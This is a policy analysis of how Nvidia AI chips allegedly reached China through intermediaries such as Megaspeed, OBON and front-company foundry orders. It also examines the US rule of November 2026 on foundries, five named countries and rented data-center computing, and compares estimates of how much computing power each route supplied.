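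One alleged order shows how a buyer can get around a supplier's checks. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. In April, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the case, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At the common eight chips per server, the order would have included more than 8,000 chips.

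If the messages are genuine, they are much better evidence of what the participants knew than a shipment record would be, but they do not establish where the servers went. Farrell describes the order as bound for Megaspeed, and selling to Megaspeed was not itself illegal in April 2025, since the company was not on the Entity List and was at least nominally Singaporean. Much of the export control case therefore depends on whether prosecutors can prove that the defendants knew the servers were going on to China.

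Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea came two months before prosecutors announced the charges involving Megaspeed, so it does not necessarily support all of them. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Shao faces a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

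Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro, Nvidia or Alice Huang. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. Megaspeed said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful".

### OBON and Aperia

The Southeast Asian company in the March indictment is reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, says OBON received at least about $2.5 billion in servers, and that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand's total capacity is only a few hundred megawatts.

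The estimate of 100 megawatts is easy to check:

power needed = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × allowance for cooling

At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 74,000 chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts a chip, so the servers would need about 96 megawatts before cooling. If the chips were more expensive, there would be fewer of them, but newer models also use more power. OBON would have needed perhaps a quarter or more of Thailand's capacity, and a little-known company could hardly have rented that much without the industry noticing. This is strong evidence that most of the servers were not running in Thailand, but it does not show that they were in China.

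Singaporean prosecutors accuse Aperia's chief executive of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia, a status that comes with Nvidia's public endorsement.

| Intermediary | Main allegation or suspicion | Charges | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers | None against the company | On the Entity List; denies smuggling |
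| OBON, Thailand | Servers sold to it were really for customers in China | None against the company in the Manhattan case | One defendant has pleaded guilty, one is awaiting trial and two are fugitives |
| Aperia, Singapore | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation | A Singapore case against the chief executive | He has pleaded not guilty |

### Warning signs

Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear business use for. That sign is easy to recognise afterwards, but sellers need something more specific to check, because many honest cloud companies are also young, have few employees and order a lot of hardware at once.

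Electricity is probably the best test. By the same calculation, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need about 177 megawatts before cooling. A supplier can ask which buildings will provide the power, then confirm the booking with their operators. Data centers are slow to build and hard to hide, so a false answer is much easier to expose than a false statement about a customer. But the supplier has to ask before it ships the servers, and a buyer ordering from several suppliers may name the same building to each.

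If a Chinese company pays most of the price of an intermediary's servers in advance, the seller has reason to ask who will control them and what will happen to them if the intermediary goes out of business. Large deposits alone don't indicate smuggling. Alibaba could have had an ordinary commercial reason to finance servers it intended to rent in Malaysia, and the public evidence on its deposits so far fits that explanation.

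A buyer that one supplier has refused may come back under another name. Super Micro blocked Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did, and the alleged Japanese order came between the two decisions. A new customer deserves closer scrutiny if it appears soon after a refusal and wants a similar quantity of the same machines, particularly if it uses the same broker.

A manufacturer's approval of a buyer is weak reassurance. Aperia and Megaspeed were both Nvidia Cloud Partners, and Grunewald is puzzled by how quickly Megaspeed became one. A server maker might assume from this status that Nvidia had investigated the company, while Nvidia was relying on server makers to check where each order went.

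## The rule of November 2026

Megaspeed could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence because it was based in Singapore and had no declared Chinese parent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ends that advantage for buyers in Singapore and four other countries. The rule also restricts data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies and makes it harder for designers in China and Southeast Asia to order advanced dies from a foundry.

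The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. Its press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS publish a rule written by someone else.

The 132-page document is an "interim final rule", which an agency can bring into force before asking for public comment. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to do this, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

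### Foundry orders

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could rebut the presumption that an advanced chip needs a licence by attesting to a low enough transistor count or having an approved packager (OSAT) do so. The new rule closes both packaging routes to many designers.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, gives the exact scope. A designer loses the packaging routes if it is located, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or any country on the US lists D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The change therefore affects both a Chinese company's design office in Taiwan and a Singaporean company with only Singaporean owners.

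The only remaining way to rebut the presumption is for the designer to be approved or authorized, and some designers are ineligible under the criteria for that status.

| Designer | Packaging routes | Trusted-designer route |
|---|---|---|
| Located in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or with its ultimate parent there | Closed (Macau: see below) | Not eligible, so the foundry needs a licence |
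| Based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with no D:5 or Macau parent | Closed | Can apply to BIS for approval |
| Based in Taiwan or an allied country, with no parent in a named country | Open | Authorized until the end of 2026 if it meets the criteria; can apply for approval |

Macau is on the D:5 side of most of these controls, though BIS usually names it separately.

A Chinese designer now has practically no way to rebut the presumption. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval, but PowerAIR, the Singapore consultancy with no website, would probably have struggled to pass BIS's review.

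The change would have made little difference to Sophgo's order, because the die Sophgo ordered was already too large for the packaging routes, but matters more for smaller dies. 이 describes the target as Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into chips below the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese designers were still getting advanced chips made. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, according to a source with direct knowledge who spoke to Reuters, some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The orders may have been lawful, since a Chinese designer with a small enough chip could use the packaging routes openly.

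### Finished chips in five countries

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

Unlike the ultimate-parent test, a country-wide requirement applies no matter who owns the buyer. If the rule had been in force in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences to deliver to it in Singapore and Malaysia, as would anyone selling servers to OBON in Thailand. Before the servers left the factory, BIS could have asked where a little-known company planned to get 100 megawatts of electricity.

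The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers and end users headquartered in the United States, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The seller still has to report the transaction to BIS, but the report does not give BIS a chance to stop it.

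That exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones. It can be defended on security grounds, since US authorities can reach a company's managers and records more easily at home. But a seller who knows that a cloud company has its headquarters in America still does not know who is using the computers, and the separate control on rented computing has no geographical limit.

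The Straits Times reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the US check how AI chips are used and would not allow anyone to circumvent export controls. Such checks would help BIS decide applications, because an official in Washington cannot easily tell whether an overseas data center has the servers its operator claims.

### Rented computing

The rule regulates rentals of computing power by controlling the supply of hardware. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule covers processors, computers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own.

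The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips:

chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

Nvidia's B200, a processor in its Blackwell series, has an advertised dense speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 36,000 gives 333.3, so a data center passes the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with 334 B200s, which takes 42 eight-chip servers. For the older H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, the threshold is roughly 760 chips.

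At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, 334 B200s would cost about $10 million, a small purchase for a large cloud company. Megaspeed's known imports of 136,000 chips would have been more than 50 times the threshold even if every chip had been an old A100. Developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips, so without a licence, the threshold lets Chinese companies run modest jobs but not train a leading model at one site.

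Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading machines across a network. If an operator provides Chinese customers with 200 B200s at each of two sites, each site supplies 7.2 million TPP, which is below the limit. But if the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million, and new chips for either one need a licence.

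The law firm expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be major subjects for comment. It advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese companies from those that serve other customers. This would make a licence easier to manage and give inspectors a definite set of computers to count.

The control also applies if an operator changes its plans. A company might buy chips for Malaysian customers and later rent them to a Chinese one, taking its rentals above the limit. That change can require a licence, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The control also covers foreign-made servers that contain only a small quantity of controlled US parts, because the usual allowance for minor American content does not apply.

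The rule still depends on what the seller knows. An operator that tells its supplier it has no Chinese customers may be lying, or it may sign one the following month. BIS expects data centers and sellers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, but a server maker has no regular access to a cloud company's customer list, so the operator is much better placed to check those customers.

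### Existing data centers and past rentals

Operators that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that an operator without a licence would lose access to new chips, but leaves unclear whether the operator would have to stop using the chips it already has. Johnson describes the 90 days as a grace period for pending chip sales, but Morrison Foerster, citing the clause itself, treats it as a deadline for data centers. Shipments already in transit have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

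The rule also has an exception for "commercial recommender" uses, presumably the software that chooses which videos or products people see. Morrison Foerster asks how this fits with the 90-day deadline. The exception could matter a good deal to Chinese internet companies, which run such software at very large scale.

In the rule, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that rented remote access to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those assertions open to challenge. If BIS thinks some of these rentals were unlawful, an operator that applies honestly for a licence could give it the details of a past violation.

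The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026, US export regulations did not bar a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. The main argument is that BIS itself advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to those regulations, and repeated that position in 2014.

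An operator that relied on those opinions has a strong defence for renting out the chips. The opinions are less helpful in defending the sales that supplied them. If a seller knew that a Singaporean buyer was a front for a Chinese company, the sale could have been illegal even though renting out the same machines was not. BIS therefore has a better case against particular hardware sales than against remote access in general, but it would have to prove what each seller knew.

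### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. The repeal removes several licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The new rule keeps an exception for manufacturing advanced computing products.

Morrison Foerster reports that the repeal restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in the D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups. The worldwide requirement is gone, so a supplier can again sell a server with B200s to a German company without a licence.

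A foundry must presume that a Singapore designer's chip is controlled, and since the repeal a controlled chip needs a licence to go to Singapore. The critics' argument that the foundry presumption meant little without an enforced licence requirement behind it therefore no longer holds for designers there.

It is less clear how the new rule treats a designer in a country it does not name. If no general licence requirement applies there, a foundry could presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a and still be free to ship it, unless it knew that the designer had a Chinese parent or that the chip was going to a restricted destination. BIS may have addressed this elsewhere in the rule, or could do so in guidance.

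### The pause at TSMC and Samsung

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had immediately ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Affected Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations but did not comment on market rumours.

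The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of several newspapers' reporting, cites a Korean report that Samsung had stopped deliveries to Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Neither TSMC nor Samsung has publicly confirmed which products it has stopped.

The rule affects many chips that are not used in data centers. Morales, in Tom's Hardware, lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk. People briefed on the matter say TSMC's affected customers include Xiaomi, which designs some of its own phone processors, and many Chinese designers of car chips. Previously, a phone processor with fewer than 30 billion transistors could go through an approved packager. A low transistor count no longer helps if the designer is Chinese.

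InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC is also holding some orders from designers outside China while it checks whether they comply. The site says the rule does not automatically ban chips made at 14 or 16 nanometres. Deliveries can resume once TSMC establishes that an order is exempt or the customer has a licence.

Industry sources told the Financial Times that they expected the US to license consumer phone chips eventually, though manufacturing could be delayed. A processor that arrives after a phone's launch date has lost much of its value to the phone maker. A delay can also hold up products for which the chip is only a small part of the cost, since a car maker cannot deliver a car without all its chips.

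China's commerce ministry has said it will take countermeasures. The cost of those could fall on companies that neither make nor buy AI chips.

### Korean foundries and packagers

South Korean companies worry that Samsung's foundry could lose orders from Chinese and Southeast Asian designers, and that packagers could lose the business that came with US approval. Six of the 24 approved packagers 이 names are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

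Small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. An approved Korean packager's attestation allowed the foundry to ship their chips, while an unapproved competitor's did not. That attestation no longer overcomes the presumption for a Chinese or Singaporean designer.

Korean packagers can still use their approval for designers elsewhere, but there may not be many such customers. Designers in Taiwan and allied countries could qualify as authorized without a packager's help, so the designers who most needed the packaging routes were largely those who have now lost them. Demand could recover a little in 2027, when authorized status becomes temporary and some companies in allied countries may need another way to rebut the presumption.

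The 이 report describes these effects as a concern but gives no figure for lost orders. Some of the business may return once licences are granted, in which case Korean firms' sales would have been mainly delayed rather than lost. The damage would last longer if Chinese designers moved to Chinese foundries while waiting and stayed there.

### Whether the cost is worth it

The best argument for closing the packaging routes is that a licence check happens before delivery. A check may delay a phone chip by a month, but nobody can recall the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

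The transistor count was also a weak test for deliberate evasion. A Chinese designer could have had a half-sized 910B made at 7 nanometres if the foundry accepted a false performance figure. Requiring a licence for such chips is a reasonable precaution.

The case is much weaker for phone processors. One that performs 40 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 320, which is a fifteenth of the main threshold of 4,800 and a fifth of the lowest threshold in 3A090.a. The law still presumes that it is an AI chip for data centers if a Chinese company designed it.

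It is weaker still for the 16-nanometre generation. Nvidia's V100, an AI processor from 2017, used a refined version of TSMC's 16-nanometre process. It had 21 billion transistors, an area of 815 square millimetres and an advertised speed of 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2,000, and its performance density is about 2.5, well below the 5.92 at which a chip with that TPP would fall under 3A090.a. A newer design might do better, but to reach that threshold it would need more than double the V100's performance for the same area. Two V100-sized dies in one package would have 42 billion transistors, so they would already have exceeded the old limit.

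BIS could therefore reopen the packaging routes for chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres without giving up much security. That would help many car and television makers. Phone processors are more difficult, because they use the same advanced processes as AI chips, and a foundry cannot always tell from the outside what a die does. Fast licensing would be safer for phone processors than a general exemption.

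It is uncertain how quickly BIS will process license applications. It has to handle those from Chinese phone and car companies, from buyers in five more countries and, by 17 February, from existing data centers. If it approves harmless chips within weeks, the rule will probably do more good than harm. If approval takes months, Chinese designers will have a strong commercial reason to move to Chinese foundries, even for products the United States never meant to restrict.

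### Buyers the rule can miss

The five-country requirement covers only the countries BIS has named. A front company elsewhere that has no visible Chinese owner can still order finished servers without a licence, unless the seller knows who is behind it. The alleged stand-in for Megaspeed in the Super Micro case was a company in Japan, which is not one of the five. Adding Japan would extend the licence requirement to many honest buyers.

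Foundries face the same difficulty with designers. The new rule lets companies in Taiwan and allied countries qualify for authorized status, so a designer secretly working for a restricted Chinese buyer could still get a foundry to accept the designer's own performance figures.

TSMC appears to recognise this. According to The Straits Times, its new guidance calls for closer examination of customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks cover orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as Southeast Asia. They could catch a front company in a country the rule does not cover, but they depend on how thoroughly TSMC investigates customers it has a commercial interest in keeping.

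Renters are even harder to identify. The control covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so it can include rentals through a middleman. But the seller of the chips has to know about the arrangement, and the middleman may be a customer of the seller's customer. A Chinese company could also rent less than the threshold from each of several unrelated operators. No single operator would see the total, and the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, adds together only linked sites.

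## How much each route has supplied

Chinese companies have probably obtained more restricted computing power by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips, and much of that renting was legal at the time. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo may have supplied about as much computing power as smuggling. Nobody outside the companies has counted the chips on any of these routes, so researchers estimate the totals from partial evidence, such as one dismantled processor or a gap in customs records.

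### A common unit

The sources count different things, including dies, processors, servers and dollars. Researchers usually convert them to "H100-equivalents" (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 data center processor:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

An H200 counts as one H100 because it is equally fast and differs only in having better memory. A B200 counts as about 2.5.

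ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria from spring 2026, equates 650,000 of Huawei's 910C processors with about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. The older 910B comes to 0.34. For the lower estimate of Sophgo's orders, 2 million dies, the conversion is:

2,000,000 dies ÷ 2 dies per 910C × 0.75 surviving packaging × 0.77 = about 580,000 H100e

Patel and colleagues give the higher estimate, 2.9 million dies. Divided between 910Bs and 910Cs as they suggest, those dies would equal about 1.1 million H100e before packaging losses.

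The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures only peak speed, so it represents some chips poorly. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e.

### Where the numbers come from

A teardown can show which foundry made a die, but only for the units someone managed to buy. The totals for Sophgo's orders come from officials and industry sources.

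Customs statistics cover whole countries, so they can reveal trade that journalists have missed. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price Megaspeed paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips.

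Two countries' trade figures rarely match, however, even when nobody is hiding anything. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese, whether or not the shipment was legal.

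Nanos and colleagues argue more convincingly from price. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, so many must contain AI chips. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, a total that includes some ordinary servers and could include licensed H200s. Under the January 2026 policy, a laboratory in the United States has to test those chips before they go to China, so a legal H200 could also leave Taiwan for one country and arrive in China from another.

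In the same article, SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, that would be about 1.15 million H100s, and the total in H100e would be higher if many were newer models. The figure is based partly on private sources, so outsiders can't check it.

Individual shipping records are more specific than national totals but cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), which researches illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one of the servers in the SemiAnalysis figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it used six months of government records and counted only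 chips named in the documents.

Unlike customs data, company and procurement records can identify the final user. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to the AI developer Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases of Nvidia chips by universities that the United States had blacklisted. These records are fairly good evidence that restricted users have the chips, but records of a purchase inside China may not show how the chips entered the country.

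An audit can count machines directly, but only where the auditor looks and only on the day of the visit. Nvidia's dispute over 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips is one example. In another case, a broker who called himself William told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. An inspector with that task may have no reason to ask whether the equipment is in the right country.

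Court filings usually describe how a scheme worked, and prosecutors may have messages and invoices that reporters never see. But the largest number in an indictment is often the value of the goods ordered, not the goods delivered. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege orders worth $2.5 billion. They also allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they explicitly say arrived there is $510 million, in April and May 2025.

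### From known cases to a national total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists described for 2024 and 2025, and estimates a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90 percent of that total comes from two disputed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed.

Epoch AI allows for the doubt. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then takes off about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. With the middle of each range, roughly 150,000 H100e are left, and the last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed:

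total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If 80 percent of smuggled chips are detected, the total is about 190,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At 25 percent it is about 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own range by this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 percent on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25 and 33 percent, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

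The number of smuggling cases found also depends on how many investigators are looking, so it could rise even if smuggling fell. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in February 2026 that the US was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling. Even the best-known count of Megaspeed's chips came from Nvidia rather than BIS.

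Epoch AI's second method estimates sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. Both numbers are uncertain, so the result ranges widely, from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e for the two years. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

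The two methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the researchers had worked separately. Several cases appear in both, and the dealer figures largely follow earlier work by CNAS, a Washington research institute. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald co-wrote that estimate, ChinaTalk built on it, and Epoch AI thanks both Grunewald and Zakaria for comments.

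### The estimates compared

In the table below, confidence is higher for totals based on a count of chips or dies than for those that depend on a model or one unnamed source. The rows can't be added together because several include the same chips.

| Route or measure | Period | Quantity | H100e | Source and method | Confidence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-company designer (Sophgo) | 2023–2024 | 2.0–2.9 million dies | 580,000–1.1 million | CSIS and Patel and colleagues: officials and industry sources, after a teardown | High that TSMC made them, moderate on the number | Usually counted as Chinese-made chips |
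| Memory in cheap packages | Early 2025 | Probably under 1.6 million stacks | Not converted | Patel and colleagues: sales figures and private sources | Low | Used in AI processors counted elsewhere |
| Foreign subsidiaries | May 2025–May 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" of chips | 500,000 or more if at least 200,000 B200s | One unnamed industry source quoted by Reuters | Very low | May also appear under remote access |
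| Remote access from China | To early 2026 | No chip count | 600,000–1.8 million, median 1.03 million | ChinaTalk: known projects plus an allowance for others | Low | Includes some intermediaries and probably some subsidiaries |
| All smuggling into China | 2024–2025 | 211,000–1.09 million chips | 290,000–1.6 million, median 660,000 | Epoch AI: model based on known cases and dealers | Low | Includes chips from the next three rows |
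| Super Micro case | 2024–2025 | About 80,000 chips ordered | 141,000 | Epoch AI: indictment | Moderate for orders, lower for arrivals | Part of all smuggling |
| Megaspeed | 2023–November 2025 | 136,000 chips imported, 50,000 missing at first audit | 111,000 for the missing chips | Grunewald and Epoch AI: import records and audit | High for imports, low for smuggling | Rented chips fall under remote access |
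| Malaysian trade gap | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | About 210,000 at Megaspeed's prices and mix | Juniewicz: customs statistics | Low | Probably part of all smuggling |
| Licensed H200 sales | December 2025–November 2026 | About 40,000 chips | 40,000 | Grunewald: own estimate | Moderate | None |

There is no separate total for chips supplied through the third-country route. Some intermediaries rented chips out, others allegedly shipped them to China, and Megaspeed may have done both.

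### Whether the routes supply almost half of China's computing power

In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. This combined share is useful for measuring how much foreign computing power Chinese developers can use, but it is of little use for estimating how much of that power was obtained illegally.

ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This consists of 460,000 from chips China bought legally, 452,000 from smuggled chips, 904,000 from Chinese designs and about 1.03 million from remote access. Smuggling and remote access together make up about 52 percent of the total.

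The estimate for remote access is the least certain. ChinaTalk started with large overseas projects, such as an Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported projects. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the amount at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the world's rental market minus the chips that leading American AI companies use, so it is a limit on what China could rent. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure.

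The next table combines these estimates, keeping ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese designs.

| Smuggled chips | Remote access | Combined share of China's computing power | Share from remote access alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 670,000 (King) | 45% | 27% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 670,000 (King) | 49% | 25% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million (ChinaTalk) | 52% | 36% |
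| 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 1.03 million (ChinaTalk) | 55% | 34% |

"Almost half" is therefore a reasonable but imprecise central estimate. The share is 37 percent using ChinaTalk's low figures for both smuggling and remote access, and 70 percent using both high figures. ChinaTalk's data also end months before Grunewald wrote, and the balance may have shifted during 2026.

Remote access supplies at least half of the combined amount in every row of the table, and 69 percent in ChinaTalk's own figures. Renting chips remotely was generally legal at the time, so most of the "almost half" was probably lawful. Smuggling alone supplied roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total. The lawful part is smaller if many overseas clusters belonged to unlicensed Chinese subsidiaries, because ChinaTalk counted projects that Chinese companies built abroad as well as ordinary rentals.

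Epoch AI says that smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power. This share is higher than in estimates that include data centers abroad, mostly because Epoch AI compares the same number of smuggled chips with a smaller total. CNAS estimated smuggling's share of only the computing power China acquired in 2024. Its median estimate was 10 percent of the capacity for training models and 6 percent of the capacity for running them.

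A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. The match is encouraging, but the article acknowledges a good deal of guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit calculations, which an H100 performs at just under one petaflop, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If the official meant 8-bit calculations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

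None of these shares counts Sophgo's dies as foreign. ChinaTalk counts every Huawei Ascend processor as Chinese, and Ascends make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e it attributes to Chinese designs. Those processors contain 1.9 million dies, which is fewer than the lower estimate of how many TSMC made. If all their dies came from TSMC, smuggling, remote access and the Sophgo orders together supplied 77 percent of China's computing power. The real share is lower because SMIC made some of the dies, but the front-company route may well have supplied more computing power than smuggling in this period.

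### Licensed H200 sales

Licensed sales have been small by comparison. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security caps total shipments of an eligible chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the cap would allow just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable processors that Chinese plants were expected to make that year.

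Hardly any H200s reached China at first. Peters told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none. By May the US had licensed about 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had still delivered nothing, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "only a very small number" had reached China (Financial News, 2026). Grunewald estimated that the number had risen to about 40,000 by November.

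Licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips, so ten customers could have bought 750,000. They received about 5 percent of that, which means US policy was not the only obstacle. TechRepublic attributes part of the delay to Beijing's distrust of the chips. Chinese companies may also have preferred to rent Blackwell processors abroad, because these are much faster than the H200 and renting them there doesn't require import approval from Beijing.

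The policy does not help a Chinese company that wants to own chips abroad. BIS will review an application to send H200s to Alibaba in China case by case, but will apply a presumption of denial to an application to send the same chips to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. Chinese companies therefore still have a reason to use third-country intermediaries.

We don't yet know whether larger legal sales would reduce smuggling. When the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, demand on China's grey market seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the grey market recovered. H200 sales have been too small to show whether legal sales reduce smuggling.

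### Whether Sophgo was an exception

Sophgo's is the only front-company foundry order publicly known to have produced a die that matches the restricted buyer's product. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that Huawei bought more than two million dies through "shell companies", in the plural, but this seems to describe the same dies, not a separate case. TSMC reportedly cut ties with PowerAIR, but no public document shows what that company ordered.

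Patel and colleagues believe TSMC has also made network switches and a data center processor for Huawei. They argue that such orders would free SMIC to make more AI processors. The motive is convincing, and Huawei could plausibly have repeated a method that had worked, but without a matching die this remains an informed suspicion.

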